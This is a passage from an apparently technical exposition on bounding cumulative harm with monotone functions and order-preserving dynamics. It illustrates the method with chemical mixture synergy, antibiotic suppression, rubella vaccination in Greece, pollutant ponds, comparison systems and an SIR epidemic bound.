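A harm function can be monotone even when k is negative. If two poisons act independently and kill an organism with probabilities x₁ and x₂, the probability that at least one kills it is x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. Here k is −1, but the formula is monotone because no probability exceeds 1.

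Toxicologists use that formula as one standard prediction for mixtures. Another, *concentration addition*, treats the chemicals as dilutions of each other. If 10 mg per litre of either chemical kills half of the test animals, then 5 mg per litre of each together should also kill half. *Quantifying Synergy* (Cedergreen, 2014) compared published experiments with the predictions of concentration addition. It counts a mixture as synergistic if less than half of the predicted concentration is enough to produce the effect, and as antagonistic if more than twice that concentration is needed. The last column below is 100 minus the other two percentages.

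| Mixtures of two chemicals | Number | Synergistic | Within a factor of two | Antagonistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pesticides | 194 | 7% | 88% | 5% |
| Metals | 21 | 3% | 86% | 11% |
| Antifouling agents (for boat hulls) | 103 | 26% | 64% | 10% |

The percentages for metals are rough, since one mixture out of 21 is about 5%. Researchers often choose mixtures because they suspect synergy, so the true frequency among all pairs is probably lower. Results for larger mixtures conflict, with synergy in one of 13 pesticide mixtures but in 61% of 33 antifouling mixtures.

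Observed and predicted concentrations rarely differed by more than a factor of ten. A regulator who adds up single-agent harms could therefore cover most known synergies by making the limits ten times stricter, but most mixtures don't need this. Singling out the chemicals responsible would avoid restricting the others unnecessarily. About 95% of the synergistic pesticide mixtures contained either an azole fungicide or an insecticide that blocks the enzyme cholinesterase, and both groups interfere with the breakdown of other chemicals in the body.

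Antagonism is the bigger problem for premise 2, because antagonism in Cedergreen's sense implies a reversal. Suppose again that 10 mg of either chemical alone kills half of the animals, but that together it takes 12 mg of each. The first chemical alone would kill more than half at 12 mg, so adding the second saved some animals. The same is true of every antagonistic pair in the table, because if producing an effect takes more than twice the predicted concentration of the pair, at least one of the chemicals exceeds the amount that would produce the effect alone. Measurement error aside, 5% to 11% of the tested pairs therefore violate premise 2 at some concentration. Weaker reversals can also go uncounted in pairs that are within a factor of two of the predicted concentration.

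Microbiologists have studied such reversals in antibiotics, where the harm is to the bacteria. *Uncovering Key Metabolic Determinants of the Drug Interactions Between Trimethoprim and Erythromycin* defines a pair of drugs as *suppressive* if the combination inhibits growth less than one of the drugs does alone. Doxycycline and ciprofloxacin are such a pair. *Improved network performance via antagonism* describes an experiment in which *E. coli* that were sensitive to doxycycline outgrew resistant ones at certain concentrations of the two drugs. Resistance acts like a lower dose of doxycycline, which suppresses ciprofloxacin less, so ciprofloxacin does more damage.

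Suppression can have an identifiable cause. *Mechanisms of drug interactions between translation-inhibiting antibiotics* models drugs that block different steps in protein production. A simple growth model explained 16 of 28 observed interactions but missed the most strikingly suppressive ones. Adding the separate steps to the model explained those too and raised the total to 20.

Comparing the full mixture only with each agent alone can miss most reversals. *When more is less* reports 169 suppressive combinations of three antibiotics, where bacteria grew faster with all three drugs than with some pair of them. In only five of these (3%) did the bacteria also grow faster than with a single drug, so an analyst who skipped the pairs would have missed the other 164. Suppression also appears only at some concentrations, so one negative test doesn't establish premise 2 across a whole range.

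### Rubella: fewer infections, more harm

Rubella is usually mild, but infection early in pregnancy can cause miscarriage, stillbirth or congenital rubella syndrome, a group of serious birth defects. Infection gives lifelong immunity, so where the virus circulates freely, most women catch it as children and are immune before they can become pregnant. Vaccinating some infants slows the virus's spread, which protects many people, but those who remain susceptible then tend to be exposed later in life.

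Greece appears to have experienced the harmful version of this shift. *Increase in congenital rubella occurrence after immunisation in Greece* (Panagiotopoulos, Antoniadou and Valassi-Adam, 1999) reconstructs what happened from official records and published studies. Around 1975, doctors began giving one-year-olds a vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella, but the country had no policy to reach high coverage or to protect adolescents and young women. Coverage stayed below 50% throughout the 1980s. In Athens, the share of pregnant women susceptible to rubella rose from 12% in 1971–75 to 36% in 1990–91.

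A major epidemic followed in 1993. Doctors notified fewer cases than in the 1983 epidemic, but the incidence among people aged 15 or over was higher. The mean age of patients in the Athens region was 17, compared with an estimate of 8.5 for infections in Athens in the early 1960s. Laboratory tests confirmed congenital rubella syndrome in 25 babies, or 24.6 per 100,000 live births, and at least seven of them died. The records for 1983 contain three cases of the syndrome.

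The data have gaps because Greece had no surveillance system for the syndrome, rubella notifications omitted the patient's age, and doctors probably missed more cases in earlier epidemics than in 1993. Panagiotopoulos and colleagues still think it unlikely that an earlier outbreak of this size went unmentioned. A World Health Organization (WHO) advisory committee is more cautious, accepting that models predict the effect but saying only that it "may have been observed" in Greece and Costa Rica (Lambach, Silal and colleagues, 2024, *Report from the World Health Organization's immunization and vaccines-related implementation research advisory*).

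The shift is consistent with premise 2. Let x₁ be the number of infections outside early pregnancy and x₂ the number during it, and count only the second group as harm. If (x₁, x₂) changes from (990, 10) to (580, 20), the total falls from 1,000 to 600 while harm doubles. Harm is still monotone, because an extra infection in either group never reduces it, but the two states are incomparable because x₁ falls while x₂ rises. A cap on all infections still limits harm, but the bound must allow for every infection occurring in early pregnancy. Premise 3 fails, because fewer infections among children now can lead to more among adults later.

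*Congenital Rubella Syndrome Does Not Increase with Introduction of Rubella-Containing Vaccine* (Frey, 2024) simulated the trade-off with population data for sub-Saharan Africa. The results depend heavily on R₀, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. The table gives the approximate long-run number of miscarriages, stillbirths and cases of congenital rubella syndrome per 1,000 births, with no campaign to vaccinate older children.

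| R₀ | No vaccination | 60% of infants vaccinated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 7 | 1 | 2 |

In the left column, without a vaccine, the burden is four times as high at R₀ = 3 as at R₀ = 7 because people catch rubella later. Infection rates are about the same at both values, since almost everyone eventually catches it. Falling birth rates also raise the burden while reducing infections, even if nobody is vaccinated.

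The mean does not capture all of the risk. At R₀ = 5, vaccinating 60% of infants leaves the mean unchanged but widens the range that covers 95% of years from 0.3–4.7 to 0.0–8.2 per 1,000 births. A regulator who cares about the worst year would therefore consider this a deterioration.

None of this is an argument against the vaccine. In Frey's simulations, every level of coverage reduced the burden for about the first 15 years, and R₀ is more likely to be below 5 than above it. Global coverage rose from 39% in 2012 to 73% in 2024. Over the same period, the estimated number of babies born with the syndrome each year fell from about 101,000 to 27,000, according to the model used in *Progress Toward Rubella and Congenital Rubella Syndrome Elimination* by Dahlke, Dautel and colleagues.

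### Repairs and their costs

The simplest repair is to restrict the amounts to a range where harm is monotone. In the example with k = −0.2, this means keeping both amounts at or below 5, where the dominating state (5, 5) correctly gives a worst case of 5. Chemical regulators often do something similar. As More and colleagues explain, a turn at the top of a dose–response curve doesn't affect a limit based on the lowest harmful dose. But the bound is valid only while the system stays within the range, so the analyst has to show that it stays there at later times too.

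Restrictions can also do harm. To avoid a rebound in congenital rubella, the WHO used to advise countries to introduce rubella vaccine only if they could reach 80% coverage with measles vaccine. Lebo, Vynnycky and colleagues (2025), in *Estimated Current and Future Congenital Rubella Syndrome Incidence*, report that 19 countries had not introduced rubella vaccine by the end of 2023, and that only nine of them met the condition. They estimate that introducing it in all 19, together with campaigns for older children, would prevent about 986,000 of 1.03 million cases over 30 years.

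The safe threshold also varies from place to place. Ferrari, Vynnycky and Winter's *Modelling to inform rubella vaccine introduction* gives an early estimate of 55% for the United Kingdom. Lambach and colleagues describe a model in which the coverage needed in Nigeria's states ranges from 0% to 76%. A single threshold of 80% was stricter than any of these places needed, and in September 2024 the WHO's advisers recommended dropping it.

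When harm is U-shaped, as it can be for temperature, the analyst can measure distance from the safest point. Let u be the number of degrees above the safest temperature and v the number of degrees below it. Harm then rises with both u and v. This requires knowing the safest temperature, which differs between cities, and the dynamics may not preserve the new order. Suppose a room warms by one degree a day. A room that starts one degree too cold reaches the safest temperature the next day, while a room that starts at the safest temperature becomes one degree too hot, so the worse start leads to less harm.

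Alternatively, the analyst can keep the original order and impose a minimum as well as a maximum. If the dynamics are monotone, simulating both extremes gives a lower and an upper limit for every state in between. A U-shaped harm is greatest at one of the two ends of such an interval, so the analyst needs only one extra simulation.

When vulnerability differs, the regulator can split the aggregate and set a separate limit for each group. For rubella this means limiting infections among women of childbearing age as well as infections overall. This requires better monitoring. Regulators could not have applied such a limit using the Greek notifications, which didn't record age. The groups also have to match the differences in vulnerability, since a limit for all adults still allows every permitted infection to occur in early pregnancy.

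If no better description of the harm is available, the analyst can replace h with its *monotone upper envelope*,

ĥ(x) = sup { h(y) : y ≤ x }.

ĥ(x) is the worst harm at x or at any state below it. It is monotone because raising x only adds states to the set being compared, and it is never less than h(x) because x is in that set. It is the smallest function with both properties. If g is monotone and never less than h, then g(x) ≥ g(y) ≥ h(y) for every y ≤ x, so g(x) ≥ ĥ(x).

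For the tank of acid and alkali, where h is |x₁ − x₂|, the envelope is the larger of x₁ and x₂. At the dominating state (5, 5), the envelope is 5, the correct worst case, whereas h is 0. For the two agents with k = −0.2, the envelope is the largest of x₁, x₂ and h(x), which is 10 at (10, 10).

If the compatible states form a lower set, using the envelope does not loosen the bound at the starting time, because every state y in the envelope's definition is also compatible. If the states have a known minimum, the envelope's bound can be much too high. For the mineral with a best intake of 10 mg, the envelope is at least 10 at every intake x, because the states below x include zero intake. If everyone is certain to get at least 8 mg, the analyst can instead take the supremum over intakes from 8 mg to x, which lowers the bound for a cap of 12 mg from 10 to 2.

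The envelope can also be hard to compute. When many agents interact in pairs as in the formula above, the maximum lies at a state where each agent is either absent or at its full amount. For 100 agents there are 2¹⁰⁰ such states, about 10³⁰, and the general problem is NP-hard. Deleting every negative interaction term avoids the search and leaves a monotone function that is never less than h, but this bound is cruder than the envelope. In the example with k = −0.2, the cruder bound is x₁ + x₂, which equals 20 at (10, 10), twice the envelope's value.

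## Dynamics that preserve order

A dominating state and a monotone harm function bound the harm at a single moment. The bound extends to later times if the dynamics also preserve the order (premise 3). For a system that changes continuously, let Φₜ(x) be the state t days after the system starts at x. The maps Φₜ form the system's *flow*, which is monotone if every Φₜ preserves the order.

Simulation alone can't establish that a system preserves order, because there are infinitely many pairs of starting states to check. The Kamke–Müller theorem provides a test that uses only the equations for the rates of change.

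### The Kamke condition

Write the dynamics as dx/dt = f(x), where fᵢ(x) is the rate of change of variable i. The *Kamke condition*, or quasimonotonicity, requires for every i that

if x ≤ y and xᵢ = yᵢ, then fᵢ(x) ≤ fᵢ(y).

If two situations have the same amount of pollutant at site i but the second has more elsewhere, this condition requires the amount at site i to grow at least as fast in the second, or shrink no faster.

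Monotone flows need this condition. If fᵢ(x) > fᵢ(y) for some such pair, the two trajectories start with equal amounts at site i, and the one starting from x immediately exceeds the other there, which breaks the order. *On convexity of solutions of ordinary differential equations* (2009) treats the comparison of trajectories as essentially equivalent to the condition.

If f has continuous derivatives and the domain is convex, the condition is the same as

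∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ ≥ 0 for all i ≠ j.

These derivatives are the off-diagonal entries of the Jacobian, the matrix of all partial derivatives of f. To get from the derivatives back to the condition, one moves from x to y in a straight line and adds up the changes in fᵢ:

fᵢ(y) − fᵢ(x) = ∫₀¹ Σⱼ (∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ)(x + s(y − x)) · (yⱼ − xⱼ) ds.

The term with j = i is zero because xᵢ = yᵢ, and no other term is negative. The line from x to y stays inside the domain because the domain is convex. The diagonal entries can have any sign, so a site may lose its own pollutant at any speed without breaking the order.

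Systems that pass this test are called *cooperative*, a term from ecology. The standard example in Hirsch and Smith (2006), *Monotone Dynamical Systems*, is a group of species in which a larger population of any one speeds up the growth of all the others. *On the nonchaotic nature of monotone dynamical systems* (2019) gives the example of sheep and grass, since grass feeds sheep and sheep fertilise grass. Because sheep also eat grass, the pair is cooperative only where the fertilising outweighs the grazing.

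Nonlinear equations can also satisfy the condition. Margaliot's lecture slides, *Monotone Dynamical Systems*, describe a model of ribosomes moving along a strand of RNA. Site i has a density xᵢ between 0 and 1, and ribosomes pass from site i to the next at rate λᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ₊₁), so they move more slowly when the next site is fuller. The density at site 2 grows faster if site 1 is fuller, because more ribosomes arrive, and also if site 3 is fuller, because fewer can leave. All off-diagonal derivatives are therefore non-negative as long as the densities stay between 0 and 1.

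### Why ordered trajectories cannot cross

Suppose two trajectories start with x(0) ≤ y(0). Because both change continuously, a component of x must equal the same component of y before it can overtake it. Let T be the time at which the first overtaking would begin, at component i. At T, xᵢ = yᵢ and no other component of x exceeds its counterpart in y. The Kamke condition then gives fᵢ(x(T)) ≤ fᵢ(y(T)), so xᵢ grows no faster than yᵢ at the moment it would have to overtake it.

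Margaliot stops roughly here, but there is a gap. The two rates could be equal at T and differ immediately afterwards, just as t² has zero slope at t = 0 and still rises above 0. *Comparison Theorem for Viability Kernels via Conic Preorders* (2020) closes the gap by pushing the upper trajectory up slightly:

1. For a small ε > 0, let z start at y(0) with ε added to every component, and let it follow dz/dt = f(z) + ε, again with ε added to every component.
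2. Suppose that xᵢ is the first component to catch up with its counterpart, at time T. The gap zᵢ − xᵢ was positive before T and is zero at T, so its rate of change at T cannot be positive.
3. That rate is fᵢ(z(T)) + ε − fᵢ(x(T)), which is at least ε by the Kamke condition. This is a contradiction, so x stays strictly below z.
4. As ε shrinks to zero, z(t) approaches y(t), which leaves x(t) ≤ y(t).

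The last step requires each starting state to have only one possible future. The equation dx/dt = 2√x violates this, because a system that starts at 0 can stay there or follow t². Two trajectories with the same start can then end up in either order. The usual way to guarantee a single future is a Lipschitz condition, which requires the rates of change at two nearby states to differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the states.

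The proof does not require both trajectories to follow the same equations. *Viable Control of an Epidemiological Model* (2015) states the general result that if f ≤ g everywhere and at least one of the two satisfies the Kamke condition, a trajectory of f that starts below a trajectory of g stays below it. For safety, this means the real dynamics f need not be monotone, as long as the analyst has a monotone model g that never underestimates a rate.

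Suppose the acid and alkali from the earlier example neutralise each other at rate kx₁x₂. More alkali makes the acid disappear faster, so the Kamke condition fails. Leaving out the reaction raises the rates of change of x₁ and x₂ and makes the model monotone. The resulting bound is safe, but it doesn't account for neutralisation.

*Robust Economic Model Predictive Control of Continuous-time Epidemic Processes* (2017) uses a version that requires only fᵢ(x) ≤ gᵢ(y) whenever x ≤ y and xᵢ = yᵢ. Neither system has to be monotone by itself. The smallest such g sets gᵢ(y) to the highest value of fᵢ(x) over all states x ≤ y with xᵢ = yᵢ. It plays the same role for dynamics as the monotone upper envelope does for harm. For the acid and alkali, this g is the model without the reaction, so no monotone model in this order can give a tighter bound.

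### Inflows and controllers

Most real systems also respond to inputs, such as discharges, rainfall or the settings of a valve. In *Monotone Control Systems*, Angeli and Sontag extend the theory to equations of the form dx/dt = f(x, u), where u(t) is the input at time t. Such a system is monotone if a higher starting state, with an input that is at least as high at every moment, always leads to a higher state. On convex domains, the derivative test requires ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ ≥ 0 for i ≠ j, as before, and ∂fᵢ/∂uⱼ ≥ 0 for every i and j.

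If the inputs have a highest admissible value ū, the analyst needs only one simulation, which starts at the dominating state and holds the input at ū. Its result bounds every other case, including those with erratic inputs.

The bound also holds for a controller that watches the sites and times its discharges to do the most damage. Any strategy the controller follows produces a history of inputs that never exceeds ū, and the bound relies only on that limit, not on how the controller chooses the inputs. It therefore holds even if the combined system of sites and controller fails the Kamke condition, as it may well do if the controller discharges less when a site is full.

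Some inputs have no single value that is worst for every variable. Suppose a pump moves pollutant from site 1 to site 2 at rate px₁, where p can vary between 0.1 and 0.3. Raising p lowers the pollutant level at site 1 and raises it at site 2. The theorem for two systems lets the analyst set p to 0.1 in the equation for site 1 and to 0.3 in the equation for site 2. The resulting model is monotone and bounds both rates from above, but it is pessimistic because three times as much pollutant arrives at site 2 as leaves site 1. Angeli and Sontag handle some inputs of this kind by reversing the order for one variable, which also changes the condition that harm must satisfy.

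### Two connected sites

Consider two ponds that exchange water in both directions. They hold x₁ and x₂ kilograms of a pollutant, and up to 1 kg flows into each per day:

dx₁/dt = −0.3x₁ + 0.1x₂ + u₁

dx₂/dt = 0.2x₁ − 0.2x₂ + u₂

Pond 1 loses pollutant at a rate of 30% per day. Two thirds of this goes to pond 2, and the rest leaves the system. Pond 2 loses 20% per day, half of it to pond 1. The off-diagonal entries, 0.1 and 0.2, are positive, and more inflow never lowers the rate of change of the pollutant in either pond, so the system is monotone. The worst case is u₁ = u₂ = 1 at all times.

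With full inflow, both rates are zero at (7.5, 12.5). The table gives the amounts in kilograms for two starting states.

| Days | From empty ponds | From 10 kg in each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (0, 0) | (10, 10) |
| 5 | (3.3, 4.5) | (7.8, 12.2) |
| 10 | (5.0, 7.6) | (7.5, 12.5) |
| 20 | (6.6, 10.7) | (7.5, 12.5) |
| 40 | (7.4, 12.3) | (7.5, 12.5) |

Every trajectory that starts with at most 10 kg in each pond stays below the right-hand column, however the inflows vary within their limits. If the ponds start at or below (7.5, 12.5), they never exceed those amounts, because the trajectory that starts exactly there under full inflow stays constant and bounds theirs from above. No lower pair of bounds would hold for all time, since under full inflow even ponds that start empty come arbitrarily close to these amounts.

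So if a kilogram in pond 1 does five times as much damage as a kilogram in pond 2, the harm 5x₁ + x₂ never exceeds 50 from such a start. But a limit of 10 kg per pond is not safe, because under full inflow pond 2 passes 10 kg after about 17 days, even if both ponds start empty. Reducing the maximum inflow to 0.8 kg per day for each pond lowers the resting point to (6, 10), which just meets the limit.

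Monotonicity does not guarantee that these amounts stay finite. Suppose the quantity is a population of algae that multiplies, and the entry 0.1 becomes 0.4. The off-diagonal entries are still positive, so the system is still monotone, but the algae now grow by about 3.7% per day in the long run and double roughly every 19 days, even without inflow. The simulation from the dominating state is still a correct upper bound, but it grows without limit.

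A linear system of two variables with negative diagonal entries is stable exactly when the product of the diagonal entries exceeds the product of the off-diagonal ones. The original ponds meet this condition (0.06 against 0.02), but the algae do not (0.06 against 0.08). Smith (1988), in *Systems of ordinary differential equations which generate an order preserving flow*, surveys a necessary and sufficient stability test for equilibria that is also easy to compute for larger systems.

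Margaliot gives an even simpler example, dx/dt = 17x. This equation preserves order, but solutions that start at 1 and 1.01 are about 240,000 apart after one unit of time. The interval between a lower and an upper simulation can therefore become too wide to be useful.

If pollutant takes a day to travel between the ponds, the system with this delay is still monotone and its resting point is still (7.5, 12.5). But the starting state now includes the amounts over the past day, so the dominating start has to lie above that whole history.

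Delays also remove the exemption for the diagonal, which is a variable's effect on its own rate. In *Delay-independent stability in monotone systems*, Devane and Lestas (2015) require that higher past amounts never lower a present rate, and this includes a variable's own past. A treatment plant that removes pollutant in proportion to yesterday's reading violates this requirement. If a pond held a lot of pollutant yesterday but holds little today, the plant still removes it at the high rate set by yesterday's reading, so the pond can end up with less pollutant than one that held little on both days. When the requirement holds and the rates are differentiable, they prove that an equilibrium that is stable and attracts nearby states remains so under any bounded delay. The delay can still considerably change the path towards the equilibrium.

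### Discrete time steps

Many models update the state once per day or once per year, with x → F(x). On a convex domain, such a rule is monotone exactly when every derivative ∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ is non-negative, including the diagonal ones. Hirsch and Smith (2005) note this extra requirement on the diagonal in *Monotone maps*. It arises because the crossing argument relies on continuous time, where two amounts must be equal before one can overtake the other. In discrete time, they can jump past each other in a single step.

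The logistic model of population growth shows the difference. In continuous time it is dx/dt = rx(1 − x), with r > 0. This has only one variable, so there are no off-diagonal entries and the system is automatically monotone. The corresponding yearly rule is

F(x) = x + r·x(1 − x), with F′(x) = 1 + r − 2rx.

The derivative is negative when x exceeds (1 + r)/(2r), which is 0.7 for r = 2.5. A population of 0.7 grows to 1.225 the next year, while a population of 1.2 falls to 0.6. An analyst who knows that the population is at most 1.2 and simulates only from 1.2 would predict 0.6, less than half of the true worst case of 1.225.

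The analyst can't fix this by restricting the model to populations of at most 0.7, because a population of 0.7 leaves that range within a year. For r ≤ 1, restricting x to between 0 and 1 works because the rule is monotone there and keeps populations in that range. For r = 2.5, the analyst can replace F with its monotone upper envelope, which equals 1.225 for all x ≥ 0.7, so a population that starts at or below 1.225 never exceeds that value.

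Simulating a continuous system numerically can cause the same problem. The simplest method, Euler's, multiplies the current rates by a time step Δ and adds the result to the state. For the two ponds, the first diagonal derivative of this rule is 1 − 0.3Δ, which is negative for steps longer than about 3.3 days. With a step of 5 days and no inflow, 2 kg in pond 1 becomes −1 kg, which is less than the result for an empty pond. The exact solution after 5 days preserves the order.

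### Bounds and convergence

Order preservation by itself is enough for the bounds so far, and sometimes for a guarantee without a time limit. Suppose that the inputs stay at their maximum and that a simulation from the dominating state m ends, after τ days, at or below m. Then

Φₜ₊τ(m) = Φₜ(Φτ(m)) ≤ Φₜ(m),

so each period of τ days is no worse than the one before it. The highest harm in the first τ days is the highest that will ever occur.

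Proofs that trajectories settle down usually require a stronger property than monotonicity. A flow is *strongly monotone* if, whenever x ≤ y and x ≠ y, every component of Φₜ(x) is strictly less than the corresponding component of Φₜ(y) for all t > 0. The two ponds have this property because extra pollutant in either one raises the amount in both at every later time. In a river that flows only downstream, extra pollutant at the lowest site never reaches the sites above it, so the flow is monotone but not strongly monotone. A flow is strongly monotone if the system is cooperative and every variable affects every other, directly or through intermediate variables. *Strong monotonicity for analytic ordinary differential equations* (Walcher and Zanders, 2009) gives a necessary and sufficient criterion for analytic f and applies it to networks of compartments.

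According to Hirsch and Smith's summary of Hirsch's main theorem, if every trajectory of a strongly monotone flow stays bounded, then under mild further conditions almost every starting state leads to an equilibrium. Such a system also can't have an attracting cycle. If a monotone system on a bounded region such as a box has only one equilibrium, every trajectory converges to it, even without strong monotonicity. Margaliot sketches a proof by Ji-Fa that squeezes each trajectory between two others that converge to the equilibrium. This result applies to the ribosome model.

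In discrete time, even strong monotonicity does not ensure that most trajectories reach an equilibrium. In their review of monotone maps, Hirsch and Smith consider the rule that takes (x, y) to (f(y), f(x)), where f(x) = 2 arctan x. States near (−2.33, 2.33) end up alternating between that state and (2.33, −2.33). The rule is monotone, and adding a small multiple of the current state makes it strongly monotone without destroying the cycle. Because the original rule is monotone and has equilibria at (−2.33, −2.33) and (2.33, 2.33), any state that starts between them stays between them, whether or not it settles down.

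Strongly monotone rules in two variables can reproduce the erratic behaviour of the logistic rule along a line of mutually incomparable states. But nearby states do not settle into this behaviour, because *On the nonchaotic nature of monotone dynamical systems* proves that monotone maps on spaces such as Euclidean space have no chaotic attractors.

For safety, where a system converges matters more than whether it converges. For example, the system dx/dt = x(x − 1)(10 − x) is monotone because it has only one variable. Trajectories that start between 0 and 1 decline to 0, and those that start above 1 converge to 10. If a regulator caps the starting value at 1.01 instead of 0.99, x can grow about tenfold, even though every trajectory converges under either cap. A simulation started at the cap would reveal this growth, which can't be predicted from the convergence theorem alone.

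## Bounding the aggregate without tracking the details

Simulating from the dominating state requires a monotone model of every site. Such a model may not be available, because the exchange between sites can be unknown or can break the order. In that case, an analyst can bound the coarse variables directly, as in the first section, where a function G bounds tomorrow's total given today's. The same approach works in continuous time and for several coarse variables together.

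Each coarse variable changes at a rate that generally depends on the whole fine state x. Suppose the analyst finds a function F of the coarse variables alone such that

dc/dt ≤ F(c) for every fine state x that the system can reach.

The *comparison system* is dz/dt = F(z), with z starting at or above c. The crossing argument from the previous section shows that if F satisfies the Kamke condition and a Lipschitz condition, then c(t) ≤ z(t) for as long as both solutions exist. Only F has to satisfy the Kamke condition, so the fine dynamics need not preserve any order. The Kamke condition holds automatically when there is only one coarse variable.

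### The total in two ponds

In the two ponds of the previous section, whatever leaves one pond for the other cancels out of the total T = x₁ + x₂. Adding the two equations gives

dT/dt = u₁ + u₂ − 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂ ≤ 2 − 0.1T.

Hence T(t) ≤ 20 + (T(0) − 20)e^(−0.1t), so any excess over 20 kg decays to zero. This bound requires only that at most 2 kg enters per day and that 10% of each pond's contents leaves the system per day. It would still hold if a controller pumped water between the ponds erratically.

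However, the total does not determine how much is in each pond. Let harm be x₁² + x₂², and suppose the ponds start with at most 10 kg between them. The table compares the bounds on harm.

| Bound on x₁² + x₂² | After 5 days | Long run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the total alone | 194 | 400 |
| Site by site, starting from (10, 10) | 209 | 212.5 |
| From both together | 151 | 212.5 |
| True worst case | 106 | 212.5 |

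In the long run, the bound on the total allows all 20 kg to sit in one pond, where harm would be 400. The site-by-site simulation rules this out because it ends at (7.5, 12.5). After 5 days, the total gives the better bound, since the site-by-site simulation must start with 20 kg to dominate every split of 10 kg. If a controller could pump freely between the ponds, 400 would be the correct long-run figure, and the site-by-site bound would no longer be valid.

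### Adding a second coarse variable

Now let harm be H = 5x₁ + x₂, as in the earlier example where pond 1 was the more sensitive. It seems natural to use H itself as the coarse variable. Its rate of change is

dH/dt = 5u₁ + u₂ − 1.3x₁ + 0.3x₂.

For a given H, this rate is highest when all of the pollutant is in pond 2, since some of it then flows into pond 1, where each kilogram counts five times as much. The lowest valid F is therefore 6 + 0.3H, and the bound grows exponentially. Yet harm never exceeds 50 if the ponds start at or below (7.5, 12.5). The bound is so loose because it allows all of the pollutant to be in pond 2 at every moment, however much has just flowed out.

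Tracking the total as well solves this. The same rate can be written in terms of H and T, which gives

dH/dt ≤ 6 − 0.4H + 0.7T

dT/dt ≤ 2 − 0.1T.

A higher T raises the limit on dH/dt, and H does not appear in the second line, so the Kamke condition holds. The comparison system settles at T = 20 and H = 50, which is the exact worst case.

*Separability of Lyapunov Functions for Contractive Monotone Systems* (Coogan, 2016) gives conditions that help in choosing coarse variables when the fine system is monotone. The distance to equilibrium, measured as a weighted sum, shrinks if every weighted column sum of the Jacobian is below zero by some fixed margin. For a weighted maximum, the row sums must meet the same condition. In the ponds, both unweighted column sums are −0.1, which is why the total works as a coarse variable. With weights of 5 and 1, the column sums are −1.3 and 0.3, so H does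 not work as the only coarse variable.

The row sums are −0.2 and 0, so the plain maximum of x₁ and x₂ gives only a bound that rises by 1 kg per day. Instead, let m be a weighted maximum, the larger of x₁/7.5 and x₂/12.5. Then m tends to at most 1, which gives the long-run limits for both sites, 7.5 kg for x₁ and 12.5 kg for x₂.

### Why the Kamke condition is needed

With two or more coarse variables, dc/dt ≤ F(c) does not by itself imply that c stays below z. Panja and Platzer (2026), in *Comparison Invariants for Verifying Control Invariance*, give a small counterexample, stated here for upper bounds. Let both coarse variables stay at 0 forever, and let

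F(z₁, z₂) = (−z₂, 0).

At c = (0, 0), F is (0, 0), so the inequality holds. If the comparison system starts at (0, 1), above the true state, its first component falls at a rate of 1 while the true one stays at 0, so the supposed upper bound is immediately too low. This happens because z₂ has a negative effect on z₁, so overestimating z₂ leads to underestimating z₁.

For a linear F the reason is visible in the solution. Suppose that dc/dt = Ac − r(t), where r(t) ≥ 0 is the amount by which the true rates fall short of the bound. Then

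c(t) = e^(At) c(0) − ∫₀ᵗ e^(A(t−s)) r(s) ds.

If every entry of the matrix exponential e^(At) is non-negative, the integral can only lower c, so c(t) ≤ e^(At) c(0). *Distributed Coordinated Control of Large-Scale Nonlinear Networks* (2015) notes that the entries of e^(At) are non-negative at all times exactly when the off-diagonal entries of A are non-negative. *Compositionally Verifiable Vector Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stability Analysis* (2024) indicates why this condition on A is sufficient. For large enough b, every entry of A + bI is non-negative, where I is the identity matrix, and e^(At) equals e^(−bt) times e^((A+bI)t). If A has a negative off-diagonal entry, one variable falling below its bound can push another above its own.

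### Vector Lyapunov functions

Engineers first developed this method to prove stability. A Lyapunov function is a quantity that falls along every trajectory until the system reaches equilibrium, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. A single function that works for a large network is hard to find, so in the early 1960s Richard Bellman and V. M. Matrosov independently proposed using several, typically one for each subsystem. Bellman used linear comparison systems and Matrosov used nonlinear ones.

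Each component of such a *vector Lyapunov function* is a coarse variable that summarises one subsystem. It may rise temporarily when neighbouring subsystems disturb it, provided that the comparison system settles down. *Vector Contraction Analysis for Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) applies the same idea to the distance between two trajectories. It splits the distance into components, which need not all shrink at every moment for the trajectories to converge.

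Dragoslav Šiljak used vector Lyapunov functions to study networks whose links can fail and reconnect. Each off-diagonal entry of the comparison matrix is an upper limit on how strongly one subsystem disturbs another. A broken link reduces that disturbance to zero, which is within the limit. So if the comparison system is stable with all links present, the network is stable under every pattern of broken links, as long as each subsystem keeps its own rate of decay.

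### An epidemic that does not preserve order

The SIR model divides a population into susceptible, infected and removed people, where removed people have recovered and are immune. Let S and I be the first two shares, so that the removed share is 1 − S − I. Suppose that the reproduction number R₀ is 2, and measure time in average infectious periods. Then

dS/dt = −2SI

dI/dt = 2SI − I.

More susceptible people make infections grow faster, but more infections make the susceptible population shrink faster. These effects have opposite signs, so the Kamke condition fails.

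A bound on I alone is still available. The removed share can't be negative, so S ≤ 1 − I, and therefore

dI/dt ≤ 2I(1 − I) − I = I(1 − 2I).

The right-hand side describes logistic growth towards 0.5. If at most half of the population is infected at the start, at most half is infected at every later time, however the rest is split between susceptible and removed people.

The true peak is much lower if almost everyone starts susceptible. Dividing dI/dt by dS/dt gives dI/dS = −1 + 1/(2S), so an epidemic that starts near S = 1 and I = 0 follows

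I = 1 − S + ½ ln S.

Infections peak at ½ − ½ ln 2, or about 0.153, when S = 0.5. By then about 35% of the population has recovered. The logistic bound is higher because it counts recovered people as susceptible. If hospitals could cope with 20% of people being infected at once, the epidemic would stay within their capacity, but we couldn't prove this from the bound. The relative gap between the bound and the peak is larger for slow epidemics. At a reproduction number of 1.2 the bound is 0.17 and the peak is 0.015, while at 10 the bound is 0.90 and the peak is 0.67.

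A different coarse variable removes the gap. Let

q = I + S − ½ ln S.

In this model q never changes, so the comparison system is dz/dt = 0. If almost everyone starts susceptible, q is close to 1. For a given q, I is largest at S = 0.5, which gives 0.153 again, now as a proven upper bound.

The exact bound depends more on the model, however. If immunity wears off, people return to the susceptible group and q can rise. If immunity lasts as long on average as the infection, the infected fraction settles at 0.25, well above 0.153. The logistic bound of 0.5 still holds, because S ≤ 1 − I however quickly immunity fades. Infections approach that level if immunity fades almost at once. An analyst who is unsure about immunity should therefore prefer the looser bound.

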